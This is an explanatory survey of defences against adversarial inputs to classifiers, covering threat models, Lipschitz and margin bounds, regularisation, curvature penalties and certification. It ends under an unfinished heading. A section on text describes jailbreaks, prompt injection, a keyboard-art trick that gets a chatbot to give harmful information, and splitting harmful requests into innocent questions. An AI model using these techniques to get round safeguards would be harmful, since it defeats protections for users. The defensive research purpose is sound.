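# Smoothing decision boundaries or anticipating attacks: how defences against adversarial inputs compare

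## Adversarial inputs and the two ways to defend against them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from labelled examples, and the rule usually works on new inputs that resemble them. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered or composed to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of such inputs to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a filter while keeping it readable. Interest grew sharply from 2014, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues fooled image-recognition networks with barely visible changes to the pixels.

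Defenders take two broad approaches. Some try to make the model's answer stable in a region around each input, so that small alterations do not change it. Others study real or simulated attacks and use what they find to build filters and detectors and to retrain the model.

### A mail filter with two numbers

A simple mail filter might use two numbers per email, each between 0 and 10. The first measures words common in spam, and the second measures words common in ordinary correspondence. If we plot the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, each email is a point. Spam falls mostly at the lower right and legitimate mail at the upper left. Training might produce a rule that computes a score by subtracting the second number from the first, then subtracting 2, and labels the email spam if the score is above zero. Emails that score exactly zero lie on the line from (2, 0)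 to (10, 8). This line is the decision boundary, the surface in input space where a classifier's answer switches from one class to another.

A spam email at (6, 3) scores 1, so the filter stops it. The sender then swaps a suspicious phrase for a blander one and adds a friendly sentence, which moves the email to (5.4, 3.6). The score drops to −0.2 and the filter lets the email through, though any reader would recognise it as the same advertisement.

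*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a system can have excellent accuracy on standard test data and still have this weakness. Random trials are not much better at finding it, and an attacker does not search at random. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion trials.

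Images give the attacker far more numbers to change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for image classifiers, contains 150,528. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a one-step attack. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) with respect to each input number, then nudges every number by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises the loss. The spammer's move above is the same attack, with two numbers and a nudge of 0.6. They argue that the attack works because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, in which small nudges add up. If the mail filter had 150,528 inputs of equal weight, a nudge of only 4/255 in each would shift its score by about 2,360. In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered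 inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

### What the attacker may do

Whether a filter counts as secure depends on its threat model, which states the assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could paint over a picture until it showed something else.

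An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose in advance. A malware writer, for example, benefits only when the model classifies the malicious program as benign.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, the numbers set by training. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe the answers. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, calls everything in between "gray-box". An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target can train a substitute model, carry out a white-box attack on it, and send the resulting input to the target, which it often fools as well.

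Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and that only something replaceable, such as a key, is secret. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that companies guard their parameters closely, which makes white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems and transferred attacks the more serious danger. They ran nine attacks across 181 image models and found that attackers did better when their substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended, so secrecy has some value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, attacks using even the weakest defended substitute reduced defended targets' accuracy by 4.61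 points more, on average, than attacks using undefended substitutes. That is a modest gain to rely on for security, and a defence that survives a thorough white-box test will also survive a less informed attacker.

The perturbation δ is the list of changes an attacker makes to an input. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the move, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), and its ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in the stated norm. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can move the email at (6, 3) anywhere within a disc under the ℓ2 norm, or within a square under the ℓ∞ norm. The decision boundary is 0.71 away in a straight line, so the disc does not reach it and the filter is safe. The square's upper-left corner, (5.4, 3.6), is across the decision boundary, so the filter fails. Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 models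 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and models for ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes, at 4/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most four steps.

Few real attackers are limited to changes that are small under a mathematical norm. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) rank attackers by how constrained they are. The most constrained must make the altered input indistinguishable from the original. Others need only preserve the content, avoid suspicion, or deliver a payload such as malware that still runs, and the least constrained can use any input. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter, for example, need only preserve the content. He can crop the picture or film it off a television because his viewers are on his side. Carlini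 and colleagues concede that norms describe such attackers badly, but defend robustness under a norm as a minimum standard. A model that fails within a small norm ball will almost certainly fail outside it, although robustness within the ball does not imply robustness in the world.

### Measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, at a stated budget. The word "tried" matters, because the quantity that people want is usually out of reach. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, write it as the robust risk:

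Pr[ there is a z with ‖z‖₂ ≤ r such that h(x + z) ≠ y ]

This is the probability that a random input x, with correct label y, has some point within distance r that the classifier h gets wrong. Computing it exactly would require searching the whole ball of radius r around every input, but an attack searches only part of each ball. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower that bound but never raise it.

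Certified accuracy, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. It counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate, a proof that no permitted change to the input can alter the answer. An input without a certificate may still be safe. For a given model, norm and radius, the true accuracy under worst-case changes lies between the certified and robust figures.

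Defended models tend to be somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. Among the public models that Fenaux and colleagues gathered, the undefended ones averaged 94.02 per cent on CIFAR-10 and the defended ones 87.72 per cent. On ImageNet the averages were 75.78 and 71.66 per cent. The two groups also differ in design, so these gaps only roughly indicate how much the defences reduce accuracy.

For systems that write text or take actions, researchers more often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It should be reported with the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that a model that refuses everything is trivially safe but useless. Success rates also do not carry over from one threat model to another, because they measure different risks. For example,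 *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, contrasts a hidden trigger planted during training with a visible patch that degrades a machine's performance.

### Regions and lists

The designer of a smoothing defence picks a norm and a radius and tries to keep the model's answer the same everywhere within that distance of each input. The relevant property is the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. The mail filter's score changes by at most √2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so an email that scores 1 must move at least 1/√2, or about 0.71, before its score reaches zero. The designer can establish this without thinking of any particular attack. But the protection ends at the chosen radius, so it does not cover a spammer who sends the message as a picture.

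The other approach is to anticipate attacks, which requires the designer to commit to a list or a model of them. Biggio and Roli describe how filter makers did this after spammers used images to evade filters in 2005. They first collected signatures of known spam images and ran text recognition on suspect ones. Spammers added noise patterns that defeated the text recognition, and filter makers then trained classifiers on the visual features of the images. Biggio and Roli call this kind of contest reactive, because each side learns from the other's last move. They recommend a proactive version in which designers simulate likely attacks before release, but they admit that nobody can simulate an unforeseen attack, meaning a type that the defender neither trained on nor modelled.

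Gilmer and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of who moves first. If the attacker must choose a method in advance, the resulting inputs follow a fixed pattern, and the defender can collect samples and train a detector on them. But an attacker who can study the detector and adjust leaves no fixed pattern to learn. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack.

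Biggio and Roli also describe how different defences affect the decision boundary. Regularisation adds a penalty to training that favours simpler or flatter functions. This flattens the decision function, so the score changes less for a given change in the input, and leaves a margin between the classes. Biggio and Roli call this margin "noise-specific" because each form of penalty suits a particular kind of perturbation.

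A classifier labels every input, even in regions where it had few or no training examples, and its labels there are close to arbitrary. Attackers look for these blind spots. Retraining on simulated attacks also closes them off, as does rejecting inputs that lie far from all the training data. This tends to draw the boundary more tightly around the known classes. In the mail filter, rejection would put a closed loop around each cluster of emails and treat everything outside the loops as suspect.

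Boundaries drawn tightly around each class also exclude some legitimate inputs. Biggio and Roli report tests on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects. A version that rejected unfamiliar inputs resisted small perturbations but made some extra errors when nobody was attacking. It failed under larger perturbations because the altered images had acquired the same internal features as genuine images of the class the attacker wanted, and no boundary can separate inputs whose features coincide.

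Adversarial training belongs partly to both families. It trains a model on inputs that an attack algorithm alters anew at each step to raise the model's loss. It uses this simulated attacker with the aim of creating a stable region around each input. Biggio and Roli classify it both ways, citing *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* once alongside older methods of retraining on simulated attacks and again as an example of robust optimisation, which they credit with smoothing the decision function.

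According to Lange and colleagues, adversarial training protects only against the attacks that its designers anticipated and tried during training. It does not directly guarantee that few inputs lie near the boundary, so a novel attack may succeed. They contrast it with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. This averages away small pockets of wrong answers whether or not any attack has found them, but they add that enough noise to remove the pockets can also introduce a good deal of error. Their criticism is right about what adversarial training guarantees, but it may understate what the method can achieve. If the simulated attack reliably found the worst point in the region, training against it would amount to training against every attack in the region. Only experiments can show how close real attack algorithms come to that.

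### When the input is text

Language models face two further kinds of adversarial input. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get the model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. NIST attributes prompt injection to the fact that these models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text supplied as data can work as a command.

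A smoothing defence needs a definition of a small change, and text has no good one. Pixel values can shift imperceptibly, but a reader notices a changed word. The edit may also change the correct label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of deleting a negation, which changes a sentence's sentiment. Requiring the meaning to stay the same is not enough to prevent this. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

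*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) defines the attacker's problem as changing the model's answer while keeping the text as close in meaning as possible. The difficulty is then how to measure closeness. NIST describes an attack in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and a chatbot that censors the plain word gives the harmful information. The drawn and plain versions mean the same thing to a person but have almost nothing in common as strings of characters.

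Rando and colleagues see a deeper problem. The right label for a photograph depends on the photograph, so it makes sense to draw a ball around a picture of a cat and require the answer "cat" everywhere inside it. But a ban on instructions for building explosives applies to every input, so there is no natural starting point to draw a ball around, and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. Attacks are also harder to score. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and many such set-ups count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.

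They also consider the opposite view, that a ban that applies regardless of context should be easier to enforce than correct classification, but reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Because there is no agreed region to protect, most defences for language models lean towards anticipating attacks. Developers train on known successful attacks or put separate classifiers around the model. A few defences borrow from smoothing by perturbing the model's internal representations, where distance can be measured, during training, or by randomly altering the prompt.

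### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof of robustness covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover attacks that violate them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) contrasts certified robustness, which provides guarantees for individual inputs, with empirical robustness, which is based on the results of actual attacks.

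Benchmarks provide empirical evidence of robustness and let researchers compare defences. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, drew models from a public ranking by robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard attack suite, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Results from a fixed set of attacks can still be misleading, because some defences raise the score through gradient masking, which hides the slope that attack algorithms follow without moving the decision boundary away from the data or making the model less fragile.

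Adaptive attacks are the usual check on a defence's claim, and Carlini and colleagues consider them the most important part of any evaluation. An attack that succeeds within the threat model refutes the claim, while a failure shows only that these attackers found no attack that worked. Experiments with unforeseen attacks measure how a defence behaves outside the region or the list of attacks it was built for. Records from deployed systems show what real attackers attempt, but Rando and colleagues warn that companies often update their models without announcing it, so outsiders may not know which version an attack defeated.

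## Proofs that connect regularisation, smoothness and robustness

Researchers first used regularisation to stop models from fitting chance patterns in their training data. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, as the mail filter does with weights of 1 and −1. For such classifiers, regularisation is provably equivalent to training against a certain kind of attacker. In deep networks, the slope of the output varies with the input, so there are bounds and approximations instead of an exact result, and a penalty can fail by controlling the slope in the wrong places.

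### The linear case

Suppose the classifier's score is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the margin changes by y(w·δ). Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, limits the size of this change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖∗ ‖δ‖

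Here ‖δ‖ is the norm in which the attacker's budget is stated, and ‖w‖∗ is its dual norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) and the ℓ∞ norm are duals of each other. The attacker can always reach the limit by lining up δ with the weights, so a budget of ε lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖∗.

If a linear classifier has weights (3, 4), an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reduce the margin of a class +1 input by at most 0.1 times the dual norm of the weights. Under the ℓ2 norm, the dual norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the margin falls by up to 0.5. The worst move is (−0.06, −0.08), directly against the weights. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the margin falls by up to 0.7, and the worst move is (−0.1, −0.1). The distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm, so an input with a margin of 1 is 0.2 away in the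 ℓ2 norm and about 0.14 away in the ℓ∞ norm.

The choice of norm can matter far more with many inputs than with two. If a classifier gives equal weight to each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, the ℓ1 norm of its weights is 388 times their ℓ2 norm. A classifier can therefore be quite flat in the ℓ2 norm and still lose its whole margin to a tiny change in every pixel.

### A penalty that equals an attacker

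A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). This loss is zero for any point with a margin of at least 1 and rises in a straight line below that. Training usually minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty is equivalent to worst-case noise. For any weights w and constant b,

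c‖w‖∗ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

equals the largest value that

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

can reach when an attacker moves the training points by amounts δᵢ whose norms add up to at most c. Minimising one is therefore the same as minimising the other.

Moving point i by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖∗‖δᵢ‖, so the attacker can add at most c‖w‖∗ in total. To show that the attacker can add this much, Xu and colleagues assume that no straight boundary separates the two classes of training data. At least one point is then on the wrong side, where the hinge loss is already rising. The attacker uses the whole budget on that point and adds exactly c‖w‖∗. If the data are separable, every point may be far enough on the correct side of the boundary that a small move adds no loss. The penalty is then only an upper bound on the damage, as it is for some widely used support vector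 machines with curved boundaries, such as those with a Gaussian kernel.

The theorem also depends on how the training points share the noise. The budget c covers the whole training set, so an attacker who spread it evenly over 60,000 points could move each by only c/60,000. A spammer attacking a deployed filter has no shared budget and can change every email by up to ε. The worst-case loss on each email is then max(0, 1 − margin + ε‖w‖∗), with the penalty inside the maximum.

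Xu and colleagues consider noise with a separate budget for each point too pessimistic. They cite earlier experiments in which ordinary regularisation often did better than training against such noise, provided the disturbances were not adversarial. This is a good reason to prefer regularisation for a noisy sensor, but an adversary does have a separate budget for each input. The theorem helps to explain why regularised classifiers tend to be more robust, but it does not guarantee that each input is safe within a chosen radius.

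According to *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011), the result gives a new interpretation of the penalty's strength, c, as an amount of noise. Similarly, choosing the type of penalty amounts to choosing which noise to expect. For example, the weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same ℓ2 penalty because both have length 5, and with a budget of 0.1 again, both lose 0.5 of margin to ℓ2 noise. An ℓ1 penalty favours (5, 0), which loses only 0.5 to ℓ∞ noise while (3, 4) loses 0.7. If the attacker's budget is instead in the ℓ1 norm, which suits changes to a few features, (5, 0) loses more than (3, 4), 0.5 compared with 0.4.

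This is the mathematics behind Biggio and Roli's description of margins as "noise-specific". Xu and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty by studying the data, for example by splitting the training set in two and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. So a smoothing defence also involves some anticipation, because its designer has to predict the kind of change, though not the attack algorithm.

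### From margins to safe distances in deep networks

A deep network passes its input through many layers in turn and produces one score per class. Its slope differs from one input to the next, so no single weight vector describes it. A Lipschitz constant L can take the place of the dual norm:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

where F(x) is the list of scores. The margin is now the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived a safe distance from these two quantities. Suppose a change δ lowers the correct score by a and raises a rival's score by b. Then a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖₂², and under that limit a + b is largest when a and b are equal, which makes it √2·L‖δ‖₂. The margin cannot fall by more than this, so the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

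margin / (√2·L)

With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant L of 5, that distance is 0.28. It depends only on the ratio of the margin to L, so doubling every score leaves the guaranteed distance unchanged, because the margin and L both double.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had earlier derived a local version that works for any ℓp norm. They tracked how the difference between two class scores changes along the straight line from x to x + δ. The total change is the integral of the slope along the line, so it cannot exceed the length of the line times the steepest slope on it. If the steepest slope within distance R of x, measured in the dual norm, is S, then the safe distance is at least the smaller of R and margin/S. For a linear classifier, S is the same everywhere and the bound is exact, which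 reproduces the 0.2 and 0.14 from the earlier example.

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that one constant for the whole input space is too coarse, because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat across each class and change sharply between classes. A global constant reflects the sharp transitions, even for inputs far from them. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than an earlier type of global bound. However, they worked out the local bound only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and the computation needed rises rapidly with each further layer.

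Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each step of the reasoning weakens the guarantee. In an ordinary network, their bound guaranteed a median distance of 0.012, while an attack needed a median change of 0.97 to succeed. They estimated that their computed value of L was about 40 times too large. Using a global constant instead of a local one contributed a further factor of only 1.13, and the step from the local constant to the attack contributed a factor of 1.82. These estimates rely on the steepest slopes the researchers found, and steeper ones may exist, but most of the gap seems to come from the calculation of L.

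They then built the bound into training. Before computing the loss, the procedure adds √2·cL to every score except the correct one, where c is the distance the designer wants to protect. The correct score must therefore exceed the others by enough to cover the worst effect of an input change of size c. The median guaranteed distance rose to 1.02. If c is set extremely high, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but cannot distinguish between classes.

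### Limits on each layer

Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, note that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the ℓ2 constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 give a product of 1,024, while ten with a norm of 1 give 1.

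Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, keep this product small during training. They show that an attack with budget ε can raise the expected loss by at most the product of ε and the Lipschitz constants of the network and the loss function. They then penalise the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix for each weight matrix W, which pushes the rows of W towards unit length and right angles to each other and holds its spectral norm near 1. Fully enforcing this after every training step would take a lot of computation, so they take one small corrective step each time. Where several branches of the network meet, they replace the usual sum with a weighted average, because a sum would let the network's Lipschitz constant grow.

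This penalty depends only on the weights, so a limit on the layers' norms holds across the whole input space, including regions without data. However, the product of these norms can greatly exceed the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. In Delattre and Cao's example of a linear network with 110 layers, the constant is about 235 and the product about ten billion.

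A limit on some layers can also fail if other layers undo it. Batch normalisation, a common component, rescales the signals between layers by dividing them by their typical spread. If a penalty halves the weights in the preceding layer, the spread halves too, and the division restores the original steepness. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that this cancelled the effect of earlier norm penalties, and included the rescaling in their own calculation.

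Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pose a harder problem. Their self-attention layers compare parts of the input by multiplying them together, so the scores grow with the square of the input. Delattre and Cao point out that standard self-attention therefore has no global Lipschitz constant. Modified versions have one, but the bounds on it grow with the length of the text and become uninformative at thousands of words.

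### Penalties on the slope at the data points

A cheaper approach is to penalise the slope only where there are training examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation". Training minimises

loss + λ‖∇ₓ loss‖₂²

where ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input numbers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method takes its name from the calculation: one pass finds the gradient with respect to the input, and another finds how the weights should change to shrink it.

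The gradient penalty is linked to robustness because, for a very small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about δ·∇ₓ loss. Under this approximation, a perturbation within a budget of ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient, as in the linear case. But the approximation holds only close to the training point. If the score is shaped like a staircase, with a training point in the middle of each step, the slope at every training point is zero and so is the penalty, but a short move in the right direction reaches an edge and changes the answer.

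The slope of the loss can also mislead when the score is linear. With the weights (3, 4) again, an input with a margin of 1, and the usual logarithmic loss, log(1 + e^−margin), the slope of the loss is 5/(1 + e), or about 1.34. Multiplying the weights and the constant b by ten raises the margin to 10, and the slope drops to 50/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.002. The decision boundary has not moved, so the input is still 0.2 away from it. The classifier has only become more confident, which flattens the loss on points it gets right, a form of gradient masking.

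Double backpropagation penalises the slope of the loss, which flattens as the model grows confident in correct predictions. Misclassified points partly offset this, because greater confidence makes the loss steeper there. Ross and Doshi-Velez also considered penalising the slope of the divergence between the model's predictions and complete uncertainty, which does not vanish as the model grows confident, but they found double backpropagation more robust in their tests. Their regularised networks resisted attacks transferred from other models but seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, as would be expected if the penalty controlled the slope better at the data points than around them.

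### Penalties on curvature and local non-linearity

A designer can guard against changes in the slope of the loss near a data point by penalising them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first compared networks before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, a one-step attack reduced the original network's accuracy to 38.0 per cent, and a twenty-step attack reduced it to 0.2 per cent. The one-step attack uses only the slope at the starting point, so the gap shows that this slope was a poor guide to the loss nearby. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0 and 56.9 per cent. The loss surface had become much straighter, so the slope at the data point was a good guide to the loss around it.

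They then worked out how curvature affects the smallest change that fools a classifier. Let g be the length of the gradient at an input, ν the largest curvature there, and c the amount by which the loss can rise before the answer changes. If a quadratic function describes the loss well near the input, the smallest fooling change has an ℓ2 length of at least

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With the slope at the input fixed at g = 1, and with c = 1, this distance approaches 1 as the curvature goes to zero. It falls to 0.5 at a curvature of 4 and to 0.25 at a curvature of 24. Even a slope of zero gives little protection if the curvature is high, because the distance then tends to √(2c/ν), which is 0.1 for a curvature of 200. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the two nearly align after adversarial training.

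Their penalty compares the gradient at a training point x with the gradient a short step away:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here ℓ is the loss, h is the length of the step and z is its direction, taken from the signs of the gradient because curvature tends to be high in that direction. The step must have a finite length because many networks consist of flat pieces joined at creases. Their curvature is exactly zero at almost any single point, so only a comparison across a distance can detect the creases. The penalty still measures curvature in only one direction at one distance, and relies on the rest of the neighbourhood behaving similarly. Networks trained this way came close to adversarially trained ones in robust accuracy, which supports the idea that low curvature is a large part of what adversarial training achieves.

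This finding seems to conflict with *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which attributed the vulnerability of networks to their being too linear. The linear case suggests a way to reconcile the two, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present them as contradictory. A linear function becomes more fragile as the dual norm of its weights grows. Reducing curvature makes the slope predictable, but robustness also requires the slope to be small.

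Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise both. They define γ as the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and the straight-line prediction ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x). The actual change in the loss is the predicted change plus or minus this gap, so for every permitted δ

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ

The training procedure searches the region around each input for the point where the straight-line prediction has the largest error, then penalises that error and the predicted change at that point. This covers the region better than a comparison at a fixed step. But the inequality requires the true maximum, which a gradient-based search may miss, so the trained network has no guarantee.

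The search makes the method similar to adversarial training, which looks for the point of highest loss instead. Qin and colleagues found that adversarial training with only one or two attack steps gave a γ of around 10, while four or more steps reduced it to around 0.1. Training against the weak attack had produced a convoluted loss surface on which that attack failed. With their own penalty, which needed fewer search steps, they trained an ImageNet model five times faster than with adversarial training.

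*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the layer-by-layer approach to curvature. It bounds the curvature of the whole network from its layers, then penalises that bound. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound is a sum of one term per layer rather than a product across layers. The bound holds for every input, but it again depends on a restricted kind of network.

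### Simpler in which sense

Regularisation is often described as a preference for simpler models, but a network can be simple because it has few parameters or because its output changes slowly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that under certain conditions these two kinds of simplicity conflict. Let n be the number of training points, d the number of dimensions of each input and p the number of parameters. Any model that fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

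(g/σ) · √(nd/p)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the variance in the labels that the inputs cannot explain, and g is how far the training error falls below σ². Fitting n points ordinarily takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with the problem, takes about nd.

The proof relies on the fact that, in many high-dimensional distributions, a function that changes slowly is almost constant over nearly all inputs. The probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels on d-dimensional inputs is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to be likely to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

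MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. For a network with a million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 6.9. It would fall to 1 with 47 million parameters and rise to about 22 with 100,000. These figures leave out the factor g/σ, which cannot exceed σ when the labels lie between −1 and 1. The bound is therefore weaker when the labels contain little noise, as they do for clear handwriting.

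The theorem assumes that the parameters have bounded size, that the model's output varies smoothly with them, and that the labels are noisy. It also assumes that the data distribution satisfies isoperimetry, meaning that slowly changing functions are almost constant on it, or is a mixture of distributions that do. Real images probably occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke consider effective dimensions of 15 to 150 for MNIST, for which the theorem would require about one to nine million parameters. They compare this with earlier experiments in which robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at three million. They call the comparison highly speculative, and the quantities compared do differ, since the theorem concerns training error and the ℓ2 norm, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on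 test images under the ℓ∞ norm.

The law also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. Bubeck and Sellke mainly used squared error, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended the law to a broad family of losses that includes the common ones for classification.

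The law sets a lower bound on steepness, so adding parameters makes a smooth fit possible but does not guarantee one. A penalty on a large network's slope can help training find a smooth fit. In a network too small for a smooth fit, a strong penalty forces training to leave some of the label noise unfitted, which is often desirable. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level has a similar effect, and the law does not apply in either case. Removing parameters raises the minimum steepness of any model that still fits the noise. Pruning has the same effect, because when only s weights are non-zero, s replaces p in the bound, apart from a logarithmic factor. The law also still applies to a small network trained to copy a large, smooth one, unless the large network is exponentially large.

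## Certificates that a prediction cannot be changed

A bound on a network's slope gives each input a distance within which the prediction cannot change, but in an ordinary network that distance is usually too small to be useful. Checking exactly whether any permitted change alters the prediction is also infeasible for large networks. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this problem is NP-complete for standard networks, so the computing time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Practical methods fail to certify some inputs that are safe. They also change the network's training or layers, or add noise, to make proofs easier to find.

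A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate shows only that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation sends a whole box of inputs through the network at once. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.1. A neuron with weights (2, −1) outputs 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2 at the centre of the box. The attacker can change this output by at most 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 1.7 and 2.3.

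The next step is usually a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its output never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of the interval gives the ends of the new interval. The interval from 1.7 to 2.3 stays the same, while one from −0.3 to 0.5 would become 0 to 0.5. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives a range for each class's score. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the input has a certificate.

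The bounds loosen with depth because interval arithmetic does not track how neurons depend on each other. Suppose a second neuron has weights (1, 1), so its output lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the next layer subtracts this output from the first neuron's. Interval arithmetic pairs the lowest value of each neuron with the highest value of the other, which gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5. But the first neuron outputs 1.7 only for the input (0.9, 0.1), where the second outputs 1.0, not 1.2. The true range is 0.7 to 1.3. Every layer adds impossible combinations like this one, and the next layer's bounds are computed as if they could occur.

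*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes a small network in which the wrong class's score always stays at least 0.3 below the correct one, so the input is safe. The interval calculation only shows that the wrong class is at most 0.6 ahead, so it cannot certify the input.

### Training on the bounds

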